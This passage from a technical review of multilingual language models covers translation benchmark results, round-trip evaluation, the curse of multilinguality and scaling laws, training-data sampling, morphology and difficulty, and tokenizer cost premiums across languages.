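| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 60.2 | not rated |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 24.1 |

NLLB did relatively well in Bhojpuri, an Indian language with little text online, where it beat the online service. It was far behind in Icelandic and Serbian, partly because it translates one sentence at a time, while the contest used whole documents. Human translations came first, or joint first, in only six of the 15 directions that had them. The translators were professionals, but nobody had checked their work as thoroughly as a publisher or court would.

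In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the professional human translation scored 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that machine translation into Maasai is largely unusable, and they found that systems often wrote Swahili instead. But since the professional translation scored just as poorly, something is probably wrong with either that translation or the ratings. Agreement among the four Maasai raters was also the lowest for any language in which WMT measured it, with a correlation of 0.17.

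For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare systems' outputs and rate nearly all the entries, instead of using metrics to eliminate some. It also added three very small languages: Ligurian and Ladin, both from Italy, and Northern Sámi.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 entries. Machine translations that people had corrected had the best average rank, 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. The model may give higher ranks to wording that resembles a machine's, and Kim and colleagues write that only human ratings can settle whether it does.

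Wayfinder and Lumen were both near the top of that ranking. Kim and colleagues call them general-purpose, but the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists both as translation systems. Wayfinder combines the work of several AI agents and checks the result, and Lumen's developers trained it specially for translation. Nearly every team now builds its translator from a language model, so the distinction between language models and dedicated systems has largely disappeared. In 2025, all but one of the outside entries used a language model.

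Tencent's Hy-MT3 is a family of open-weight language models specialised in translation, covering 102 languages. The largest has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Tencent compared the models with other systems on FLORES-200 and the WMT 2026 texts. The scores below come from GEMBA, with an open-weight OpenAI model as the judge. The FLORES columns average the scores for translations into and out of English.

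| System | 33 main languages | 64 lower-resource languages | WMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.1 | 89.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |
| Hy-MT3, largest | 91.4 | 87.2 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 87.5 | 78.4 | 67.0 |
| Tower-Plus-72B | 78.4 | 53.0 | 64.1 |

The first three models reasoned before translating, which makes them slower and more expensive to run, while Hy-MT3 answered directly. They lost only 2 to 4 points in the lower-resource languages, compared with 9 for Microsoft's service and 25 for Tower-Plus, an older open-weight translation model.

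Small differences in this table mean little, because the choice of judge can change the order. When Tencent used DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges instead, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest average over all the general translation tests. With OpenAI's judge, it came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. The FLORES sentences have also been public since 2022, so models may have trained on them. Tencent left the hardest languages, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, out of the WMT column.

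Translations of real requests also contain more errors than these averages suggest. Tencent tested its previous model, Hy-MT2, on 5,000 samples from real use. It found that 56% of the outputs had at least one accuracy problem and 21% had missing or added material. Hy-MT3 cut the latter share by 74%, to between 5% and 6%.

### Why translating into a language is harder

BLOOM translated much better from Swahili than into it, because writing a language takes fuller knowledge than reading it. A model can guess an unfamiliar Swahili word from the rest of the sentence when reading, but has to know the word to write it. A model translating out of English may also have to supply information the English doesn't contain. For example, a French translation of "Are you ready?" has to use either *tu* or *vous*.

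Models also mistakenly use a related language or script that they handle better. Besides the Swahili and Modern Standard Arabic, Kocmi and colleagues found Hindi in translations into Marathi, and Hindi's script in translations into Kannada. When they asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for Serbian in Cyrillic, it wrote 99.7% of the words in Latin letters. Models hardly ever make these mistakes when translating into English.

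Part of the difference comes from the scoring. English words have few forms, while a Swahili verb can have hundreds, so a system translating into Swahili has more ways to miss an exact match. Scores for translation into English and into Swahili therefore aren't quite comparable.

All 23 directions in the 2026 WMT contest are into languages other than English, which is harder than translating into English. Results for translation out of English matter to someone who wants to publish in Kazakh, but they can understate how well a system translates a Kazakh question into English before answering it.

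### Translating there and back

In a round-trip test, a model translates an English text into another language and then back into English, and a judge compares the two English texts. The test needs no reference translation, and the judge only has to know English.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces a round-trip translation test called Lost in Translation. It sends 200 texts through each of eight sequences of languages. A fifth of the texts are academic abstracts and a fifth are informal writing with slang and idioms. The rest test meaning that depends on context, such as politeness or what a speaker implies. A language model judges the result by marking errors in the style of MQM.

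Skorobogat and colleagues report the average MQM score out of 100 and the percentage of texts that score at least 80, the level they regard as good enough to use without human review. These two results can differ a lot. A model that scored 79 on every text would have an average of 79 but a pass rate of 0%.

Leading open-weight models had average scores above 88 for sequences of high-resource languages and below 50 for low-resource ones. Skorobogat and colleagues describe the low-resource output as unusable. But errors build up over a sequence of translations, so a final score below 50 doesn't mean that each translation was that bad. If each one preserved 85% of the meaning, four in a row would preserve only 52%.

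They used the percentage of texts scoring at least 80 to compare their test with more familiar ones. They ranked six model versions (three open-weight models, each with and without reasoning) by their user ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Round trips gave almost the same ranking, with only one neighbouring pair swapped and a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation was −0.26 for INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions, and −0.09 for a translated mathematics competition.

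This is because those two tests mainly measure knowledge and mathematics. Skorobogat and colleagues examined one Qwen model's mistakes on INCLUDE and found that over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese were factual errors, not misunderstood questions. Round-trip translation, by contrast, exposed missing passages, invented content and gradual changes of meaning. Still, six versions of three models are a small sample, and the comparison with users covered only seven languages, all high-resource.

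Burkert and colleagues' M-GATE benchmark uses round trips through 29 languages, including Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. It tests 53 models in 82 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off. Models from three companies judge the results together, which limits the effect of any one judge's preference for its own output. Burkert and colleagues checked the judges' assessments against those of professional annotators. They keep the test texts private so that developers can't train on them.

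Translation quality closely followed the amount of web text in a language. It correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation. Translation was much worse for low-resource languages, but the gap has narrowed with successive model releases. Reasoning reliably improved translation, and Tencent's results suggest that it helps most where text is scarce. Reasoning raised Gemma 4's GEMBA score by 4 points in the 64 lower-resource languages and by less than 1 point in the 33 main languages.

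Guo and Sasano (2026), in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, found a weaker link with web text. They tested round-trip translation through 37 languages on six smaller open-weight models, and the correlation between performance and the amount of text was only 0.20 to 0.51. How much a language's sentence structure differs from that of English mattered more, with correlations of −0.60 to −0.72. Korean, for instance, did worse than its amount of text would suggest. The two results are compatible. Each of the 37 languages makes up at least 0.1% of Common Crawl, while M-GATE includes languages with as little as 0.0001%, and other differences can matter more among languages that all have a fair amount of text.

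### What a round trip can hide

A text translated into another language and back can return intact even if the first translation was bad. Suppose a model translates "She works at a bank" into French with *rive*, which means riverbank. Translating *rive* back can give "bank" again, which hides the mistake. A wrong choice between *tu* and *vous* is hidden too, because both become "you". A model that writes Swahili when asked for Maasai may still translate the text back perfectly.

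The simplest way for a system to pass a round-trip test, in which text is translated out of English and back, is to leave the text in English. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that only older systems did this, and they found that leading models reproduced even awkward phrasing. However, in 2025 Kocmi and colleagues saw several systems copy large parts of the English source, especially the small models CommandR7B and EuroLLM-9B. A program that identifies the language of the intermediate translation would catch most such cases, though it may confuse closely related languages such as Serbian and Croatian.

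Grammar mistakes are harder to catch, because a model can often translate its own faulty sentence back correctly. M-GATE therefore has a separate grammar test. Linguists wrote sentences in each language whose correctness depends on rules English doesn't have, such as vowel harmony in Finnish, where the vowels of an ending have to match those of the word. The model has to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and many models that translated competently scored close to 0. They mostly accepted sentences that were wrong.

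These scores are low partly because Burkert and colleagues kept the sentences that current models did worst on. Open-weight models did far better on Chen and Jumelet's more ordinary sentence pairs, at least in languages with plenty of text. M-GATE's grammar test therefore shows that models have weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often those weaknesses spoil a translation.

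## Does adding languages make a model worse at each of them?

Adding languages usually makes a model slightly worse at each of them if the model stays the same size. Languages with little text are the main exception, because text in other languages helps them up to a point. A larger model avoids most of the loss. The most detailed estimate so far is that covering four times as many languages just as well takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text. Some languages may also be inherently harder for models. Unequal amounts of text and badly fitting tokenizers probably explain much of the disadvantage of languages with many word endings, which once seemed to be examples.

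### Transfer and competition

Training on text in one language can improve a model's performance in others through cross-lingual transfer, but it can also make it worse. A training update that improves predictions in Thai may change parameters that the model also uses for Finnish. A larger model has more parameters, so it can more easily learn one language without disrupting the other. Adding languages can also hurt performance because each existing language gets less training if the total amount stays the same.

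In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced Facebook's XLM-R and named this problem the "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages, then tested them on XNLI, where random guessing scores 33%. Increasing the number of languages from 7 to 15 raised accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

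A wider model trained on 30 languages matched the original 7-language model, but an even wider one trained on 100 still did worse. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the tokenizer, whose 150,000 entries were shared by all the languages. In a separate test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and shrank the rest of the model to keep the parameter count constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so languages compete for vocabulary as well as for parameters.

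Competition for vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the curse also appears in models that have no vocabulary. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studies models that read text as images. Performance in the four original languages fell on all five benchmarks as the number of languages grew. Reduced training can't explain the drop either, because each language got the same amount of data and computing in every multilingual version. A larger model with all the languages beat the small four-language model on all five benchmarks, though a large model with only four languages might have done better still.

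*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a much steeper decline on a narrow task, turning informal spellings such as "u" into standard ones. On average, performance on a language was best when the model covered two or three languages and about 40% lower when it covered 12, even though the total amount of training data grew with each addition. When the total was capped, the drop was 52%, probably because each language also got less training.

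In principle, a model should need little extra capacity to handle many languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's embedding space, where lists of numbers represent meaning, only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore takes no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. But the proof shows only that a good arrangement of embeddings exists. Training may not produce it, and the same paper observed a curse of multilinguality in actual models.

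### Who gains and who loses

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) tested the effect language by language in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, training over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. Each model had one target language, with between one million and one billion tokens of text. The team added up to a billion tokens from ten other languages, either the most similar to the target or the least similar. They kept the target language's text and tokenizer the same, so any change in the model's score on that language came from the added languages.

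They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect. For languages with only a million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped as much as having 33% more text in the target language. Adding dissimilar languages helped as much as having 22% more. These gains are small, since 33% of a million tokens is about as long as two or three novels. Adding a billion tokens instead of 100 million didn't help any further.

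When a language already had a billion tokens of its own text, adding other languages always made the model worse at it. In the largest models, adding a billion tokens from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target language's text. In the smallest models, it did as much harm as removing 88%, which suggests that limited capacity was the cause. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, although they had been more helpful to languages with little text of their own.

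The largest of these models had only 45 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than BLOOM. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 3 billion parameters and found no significant curse of multilinguality. English made up 40 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, and 25 to 400 other languages shared the rest. When each of these languages kept its natural share of the web text, the average penalty per token in English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. The penalty in the other languages also stayed steady.

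That result is weaker than it sounds. The 375 added languages are the rarer ones, so under natural shares they probably added little text to the mixture. When the team gave rarer languages a larger share, the English penalty rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and the penalty in other languages rose by up to 0.1. The experiment also started at 25 languages, so it can't show how much the first 25 hurt performance.

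Foroutan and colleagues blame limited capacity and bad data rather than the number of languages. Bad data is a plausible cause because automatic sorting of web pages by language often fails for small languages. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit of mC4, the web collection used to train Google's mT5, which found that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Giving such a language a larger share of the training data also adds more bad text.

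Foroutan and colleagues found that adding English text didn't make models worse at 30 other languages as long as the amount of text in those languages stayed the same, even when English reached 60% of the total. They also found that models that began with English or a few large languages ended up about as good at the remaining languages as models trained on all the languages from the start.

### How often to show each language

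Builders choose how often a model trains on each language's text, usually by sampling each language in proportion to *n*^*a*, where *n* is its number of tokens and *a* is a constant they set.

If a model is trained on two languages, one with 1,000 times as much text as the other, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.3 raises the smaller language's share of the training from 0.1% to 11%. If the total training equals one pass through all the text, the model goes through the smaller language's text about 112 times, and a ninth of the larger language's text goes unused.

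Conneau and colleagues found that a higher exponent helped English and French, a lower one helped Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall result. But they used small models, which hid the harm repetition can do. Chung and colleagues trained three sizes of model with the same exponent and measured how well each predicted Yoruba text it hadn't seen. The smallest showed no obvious problem. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, clearly got worse as training went on, because it was memorising the repeated Yoruba pages. In a longer run, even the smallest model began to memorise them.

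Their alternative, UniMax, limits how many times the model may pass through any language's text. The builder sets a total training budget and a maximum number of passes, and a program works through the languages from the one with the least text to the one with the most. Each language gets an equal share of the remaining budget, unless that share would exceed the maximum number of passes. In that case, the language gets only the maximum, and the rest of its share goes to the languages with more text.

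The table applies the three methods to four imaginary languages, with a budget of 300 billion tokens and a maximum of four passes. All figures are in billions of tokens.

| Text available | Training at *a* = 1 | Training at *a* = 0.3 | Training with UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 246 | 146 | 108 |
| 200 | 49 | 90 | 108 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 18 | 4 |

At *a* = 0.3, the model makes 18 passes through the smallest language's text. UniMax cuts this to four and gives most of the freed training to the language with 20 billion tokens, which has enough text to benefit. The two largest languages get equal amounts of training, even though one has five times as much text as the other.

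In a test of question answering in nine languages, UniMax scored 83.1, compared with 82.8 for the usual exponent (*a* = 0.3) and 81.2 for *a* = 1. In the largest models, English made up nearly 48% of the training when sampling at *a* = 1 and about 1% with UniMax, but the English score was only about 1% better with the larger share. Chung and colleagues attribute the small difference to transfer from other languages into English.

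Capping how often text is repeated prevents wasted training but doesn't fix the shortage of text. A cap of one pass gave slightly better scores than a cap of five or ten, though it leaves a large model with almost no training text in its smallest languages.

### ATLAS and the price of another language

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters to work out how model size, text and languages trade off. They trained the models on text from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in over 400 languages, and tested them in 48 languages. They adjusted the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, to make it comparable between tokenizers.

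Their first formula starts from the law by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as parameters and training tokens increase. It replaces the number of tokens with an effective amount of text:

effective text = own text + Σ τ(*i*) × text in language *i* + τ(other) × all remaining text

Each weight τ represents how much a token in another language is worth to the language under test. A token with a weight of 0.1 is worth a tenth of a token in the language itself. The formula also discounts repetition. If a language has *U* different tokens and the model trains on *D* of them, counting repeats, the first pass counts in full. After that, the text is worth:

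*U* × [1 + (1 − *e*^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1)))/λ]

A larger λ means that repeats lose their value faster. However long the training continues, the total can't exceed *U* × (1 + 1/λ).

The team tested the formula on language mixtures they had left out when fitting it. It explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 70% for the best earlier formula. For the largest models, the new formula explained 89% of the variation, while the earlier ones were less accurate than predicting the average loss every time.

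A second formula deals directly with the curse of multilinguality. It comes from experiments with 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, in which every language got the same share of training:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ/*N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ/*D*^β

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' law with the number of languages, *K*, added. *L* is the loss in one of the languages, *L*∞ is the part of that loss that no amount of training removes, and *N* is again the number of parameters. *D* counts only the training tokens in the language under test. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants, and α and β determine how fast the loss falls with more parameters and more text. φ and ψ determine how *K* affects each term.

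Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. The positive φ means extra languages use up capacity, and the negative ψ means they reduce the need for text in each language. If the number of languages quadruples while model size and text per language stay the same, the capacity term grows by about 16% (4^0.11 = 1.16) and the text term shrinks by about 5% (4^−0.04 = 0.95).

A developer can keep the loss unchanged by restoring each term to its old value, which takes 4^(φ/α) times as many parameters and 4^(ψ/β) times as much text per language. The published results imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15.

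| Quantity | Change for four times as many languages |
|---|---|
| Parameters | × 1.4 |
| Text per language | × 0.68 (32% less) |
| Total text | × 2.74 |
| Training compute | × 3.8 |

Training compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so a model with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens takes about 3.84 times the original compute to train. Training four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times. The single large model therefore saves only about 4% of the training compute, and it needs 40% more compute to process each token when people use it. Its main advantage is that it needs 32% less text in each language, which matters most where text is scarce.

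The formula is least reliable for those languages. It doesn't account for repeated data, and Swahili has only 770 million tokens in MADLAD-400, so equal sampling would quickly start repeating them. The mixtures also became more varied as they grew. The smallest have mostly large languages such as German and Hindi, while the one with 50 also has Bambara, Ewe and Samoan. Some of the apparent loss in performance from adding languages may therefore come from adding more distant ones.

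### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much one language helps another. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on equal parts of the target and a helper language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. With both counts in billions of tokens, the transfer score is:

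score = (84 − tokens needed by the two-language model) / 42

A score of 0 means that the second model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the helper made no difference. The score is +0.5 if the model needed only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion because the helper slowed its learning.

English was among the five best helpers for 19 of the 30 languages shown in the main results, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Hebrew was among them for 11, which is harder to explain. Sharing a script helped more than belonging to the same language family, though both mattered. But the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script, at −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, those averages mean that the two-language model needed about 12% and 20% more text in the target language, respectively, than the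 model trained on that language alone.

One language often helped another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A (the correlation was −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi helped each other unequally. Interference decreased as models grew, and the scores of badly matched pairs moved closer to zero.

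Longpre and colleagues think a shared script helps because the languages can then share tokens. The pixel language models, which have no tokens to share, offer some support, since adding languages in familiar scripts hurt them about as much as adding languages in new ones. But Chang and colleagues found that similar sentence structure mattered most. It explained 24% of the variation in how well their low-resource models did, and including shared vocabulary and geographical closeness raised this only to 26%.

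The transfer scores are also weak evidence about low-resource languages. Only 80 or 90 of the 1,444 language pairs have direct measurements (the paper gives both figures), all between ten widely written languages. A statistical model estimated the rest from smaller experiments, including the finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language. The score also rests on the assumption that a builder could use more text in the target language instead of adding a helper language. A builder who has already used all the available Swahili text can't do that, so a helper with a negative score may still be worth adding.

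### Starting afresh or fine-tuning

A team that wants a good model in one language can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared these options in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model started ahead in every case. The model trained from scratch caught up after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

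For most languages, that makes the multilingual model the better choice. In MADLAD-400, French has 363 billion tokens and Russian 705 billion, but Chinese has only 125 billion and Hindi under 8 billion. A Hindi model trained from scratch would have to repeat its text at least 18 times to reach even the lower figure, and a model learns less from each repetition.

The comparison leaves out the initial training of the multilingual model, which is fair if someone else has already released one. The crossing point also depends on how good that model is. It was trained on a billion tokens according to the paper's main text, but a trillion according to the appendix. The appendix's figure is more believable, since a model of this size would have learned little from a billion tokens.

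All the ATLAS results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the transfer and fine-tuning comparisons come mainly from models with 2 billion. The results also measure loss, not success at a task. A small rise in loss may not visibly change a chatbot's answers, or it may turn a usable translation into a bad one. The strongest commercial models now answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, so capacity probably isn't a serious limit for them. But their makers haven't published comparisons with equally large models trained on fewer languages, which would show how much the extra languages reduce performance in each one.

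### Are some languages harder in themselves?

Even with equal amounts of text, some languages might be harder for a model to learn. The main candidates are languages with many word forms, such as Finnish, because each form appears less often in the text and the model has more endings to choose from.

*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) tested this on translations of the same text, so that differences in subject matter couldn't affect the result. Models did worse in languages with many inflections, which are changes in word form that mark things like case and tense. The difference nearly vanished when the researchers removed the inflections. This could be because inflections carry extra information that is hard for any model to predict, or because the models were bad at learning them.

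Later studies disagreed. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 69 languages using Bible translations. According to Shani and colleagues, the number of distinct words in a text predicted difficulty better than grammatical features did. *Morphology Matters* (Park, Steimel and colleagues, 2020) used Bible translations in 92 languages and did find a link between difficulty and word structure. But the link was weaker when words were split into meaningful parts instead of by byte-pair encoding, the method behind BLOOM's tokenizer, so at least some of the difficulty came from the tokenizer.

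*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish tend to add a separate piece for each grammatical feature. For example, *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb) consists of *araba* (car), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object). Fusional languages such as Spanish combine several features in one ending, so the *-o* of *hablo* ("I speak") marks person, number and tense together.

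Arnett and Bergen first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. The gap appeared in benchmark scores for BLOOM and other multilingual models, even after adjusting for each language's share of the training data. It also appeared in nearly 2,000 single-language models trained on matching numbers of tokens. The researchers then tested three explanations for the gap.

The first explanation was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, but they found that tokenizers separated stem from ending correctly more often in agglutinative languages. The second was that tokenizers represent these languages less efficiently, and they found some evidence for this. The third was that some languages need more bytes to express the same content, so the same amount of data contains less content in those languages. The performance gap shrank the most in models whose training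 text had been adjusted for this difference. They concluded that no language is harder to learn because of how it builds words.

### Does more text remove the difference?

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that Arnett and Bergen's evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. After the adjustment for bytes, the remaining gap had a *p*-value of 7.7%, meaning that if the two types of language were equally easy, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about once in 13 tries. That is above the usual 5% threshold for declaring a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is zero.

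The adjusted models' tokenizers also had bigger vocabularies than the earlier ones and were trained on more text, so the adjustment for bytes may not be the only reason the gap shrank. The comparison also used perplexity, which, unlike the benchmark scores, isn't comparable between languages with different tokenizers and test texts. This weakens the evidence that the gap disappeared, and equally some of the evidence that there was a gap to begin with.

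Poelman and colleagues also criticise the test of where tokenizers cut words. It checks only the boundary between the stem and what follows, so a tokenizer that splits "gathered" into eight single letters gets a perfect score. In a Turkish word with several endings, the test doesn't cover the later boundaries. When Poelman and colleagues checked those too, tokenizers usually missed them more often than the first one, and neither type of language scored consistently better.

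In their January 2026 survey, Shani and colleagues largely side with Arnett and Bergen, attributing most differences between languages to tokenizers, how computers encode each script, unequal training text and competition within shared models. They point out that the same word structure can look like a handicap with one tokenizer and nearly harmless with another, which is a good argument against ranking languages by difficulty. But they rely on Arnett and Bergen for several of their main claims, so the survey isn't independent confirmation. They also usually report that gaps shrink, rather than vanish, when researchers correct for these factors.

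Both papers also note that children learn their native language reliably whatever its word structure. That shows agglutinative languages aren't too hard for people, but children learn from speech, with people and objects around them. A language model is trained only on text, and on far more words than a child hears.

ATLAS fits a separate scaling law to each of six languages, but these laws can't show which language is harder because their exponents change too much with the tokenizer. Longpre and colleagues say the six languages benefit similarly from more text and parameters, yet the exponents they report, which determine how fast loss falls, range from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French. When they replaced the single-language tokenizers with a multilingual one, the exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for English and fell from 0.64 to 0.45 for French.

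Guo and Sasano found that models translate worse through languages whose sentence structure is unlike English, but this doesn't show that those languages are intrinsically harder. Korean may be hard for a model trained mostly on English and much easier for one trained mostly on Japanese, whose word order is similar to Korean's.

A proper test would train models on translations of the same large body of text, give each language a tokenizer suited to it, and compare the total penalty on sentences with the same meaning. Nobody has done this at scale, partly because few texts besides the Bible exist in enough languages. Some languages may still be inherently slightly harder for models to learn, but the effect would be hard to notice next to the differences in training text. The MADLAD-400 dataset, for example, has about 3,600 times as much English as Swahili.

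## Why does the same text cost more in some languages?

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer for GPT-4o, a text takes about 23% more tokens in Spanish than in English, and almost seven times as many in Amharic. Tokenizers learn their vocabularies mostly from English and a few other large languages, and many scripts also take more bytes to store. Newer tokenizers have reduced the extra cost greatly for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, but much less for Amharic and Yoruba.

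### Building a vocabulary from pairs

Most current tokenizers, including BLOOM's, use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Suppose the training text contains only "tea" five times, "team" four times, "sea" twice and चाय, the Hindi word for tea, once. A computer stores each English letter as one byte and each of the three Hindi characters as three, so चाय starts as nine bytes.

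| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 11 | ea |
| 2 | t + ea | 9 | tea |
| 3 | tea + m | 4 | team |
| 4 | first two bytes of each Hindi character | 3 | a fragment of a character |

If the builder stops after three merges, "tea" and "team" are one token each, "sea" is two, and चाय is still nine. The fourth merge shortens चाय to six tokens, and five more merges would make it a single token.

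Building a real tokenizer takes 100,000 or more merges on a huge body of text, but frequent words still get whole tokens first. The builder fixes the vocabulary before training the model. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) puts GPT-6.1's vocabulary at about 200,000 entries. The English word "meeting" is one of them, but the Swedish *mötet* ("the meeting") isn't, so the tokenizer splits it into *mö* and *tet*.

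### What the script adds

Nearly all text on the web is stored in UTF-8, a standard that assigns each character one to four bytes. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, and an Arabic, Greek or Cyrillic letter takes two. A character in Chinese, Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Malayalam or Ethiopic (the script of Amharic) takes three.

Encoding a character as several bytes hardly matters if its script is common in the tokenizer's training text, because the tokenizer merges the bytes early. In a rare script, the bytes stay separate, so a single character can take two or three tokens, according to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico.

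A three-byte script doesn't always make text cost more. In Chinese, one character is often a whole word, such as 茶 for tea, and Chinese developers train their tokenizers on plenty of Chinese. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found that the tokenizer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 16% fewer tokens for a Chinese text than for the same text in English.

Yoruba text is expensive although it uses the Latin alphabet. Many of its vowels have a dot below, a tone mark above, or both. The letter ọ̀ has both and takes five bytes. Swahili also uses the Latin alphabet and has little text online, but it has no such marks and costs much less.

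### From tokens to price

The token premium compares the same content in two languages:

token premium = tokens in the language / tokens in English

CLEAR, a research coalition that studies how fairly AI treats different languages, gives the example of a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. The premium is therefore 2 for Malayalam and 6 for Amharic. The table below applies these premiums to a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, which was GPT-4o's price in May 2026 according to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026). The last row assumes that the model can take into account at most 128,000 tokens at once, a limit called the context window.

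| | English | Malayalam | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 13 | 26 | 78 |
| Token premium | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of reading a million such sentences | $32.50 | $65 | $195 |
| Such sentences that fit in the window | 9,846 | 4,923 | 1,641 |

The model's replies also cost more in these languages, and companies usually charge several times more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. A model writes one token at a time, so replies that need more tokens also take longer. A reply that takes 5 seconds in English would take about 30 seconds in Amharic.

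For one person, the extra cost can be tiny. Roy and colleagues measured short explanations of programming errors, which averaged about 50 tokens in English. Having GPT-4o read a thousand of them cost 7 cents more in Bengali than in English. At that rate, a company that handles 100 million such requests would pay an extra $7,000.

The smaller effective context window can matter more than the higher price. Roy and colleagues estimate that a 128,000-token window holds only as much Bengali text as 82,000 tokens would hold in English. In IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLEAR's study, an investor in Indian AI companies gives the example of a tutor, which has to remember a student's earlier mistakes and explanations to teach well. In a language with a high premium, that history fills the window sooner, and the teaching gets worse.

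Energy use also rises with the number of tokens. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a text with six times as many tokens takes at least six times the computing. The increase is larger for long texts because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and that work quadruples when the number of tokens doubles.

The premium is only a rough guide to energy use. A model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, which takes less energy per token than generating them one by one. It may also give a longer answer in one language than in another, or reason in English whatever language the user writes in.

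### How premiums have changed since 2023

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4 used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for the same text in English, 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian and 3 times as many for Arabic. The highest ratio was around 15, for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, found that speakers of many languages supported by commercial services paid more and got worse results. These speakers also tended to live in regions where the services were already less affordable.

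Câmara has since measured seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table shows the premiums for four of the tokenizers.

| Language | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| Arabic | 2.72 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 5.15 | 2.97 | 1.53 |
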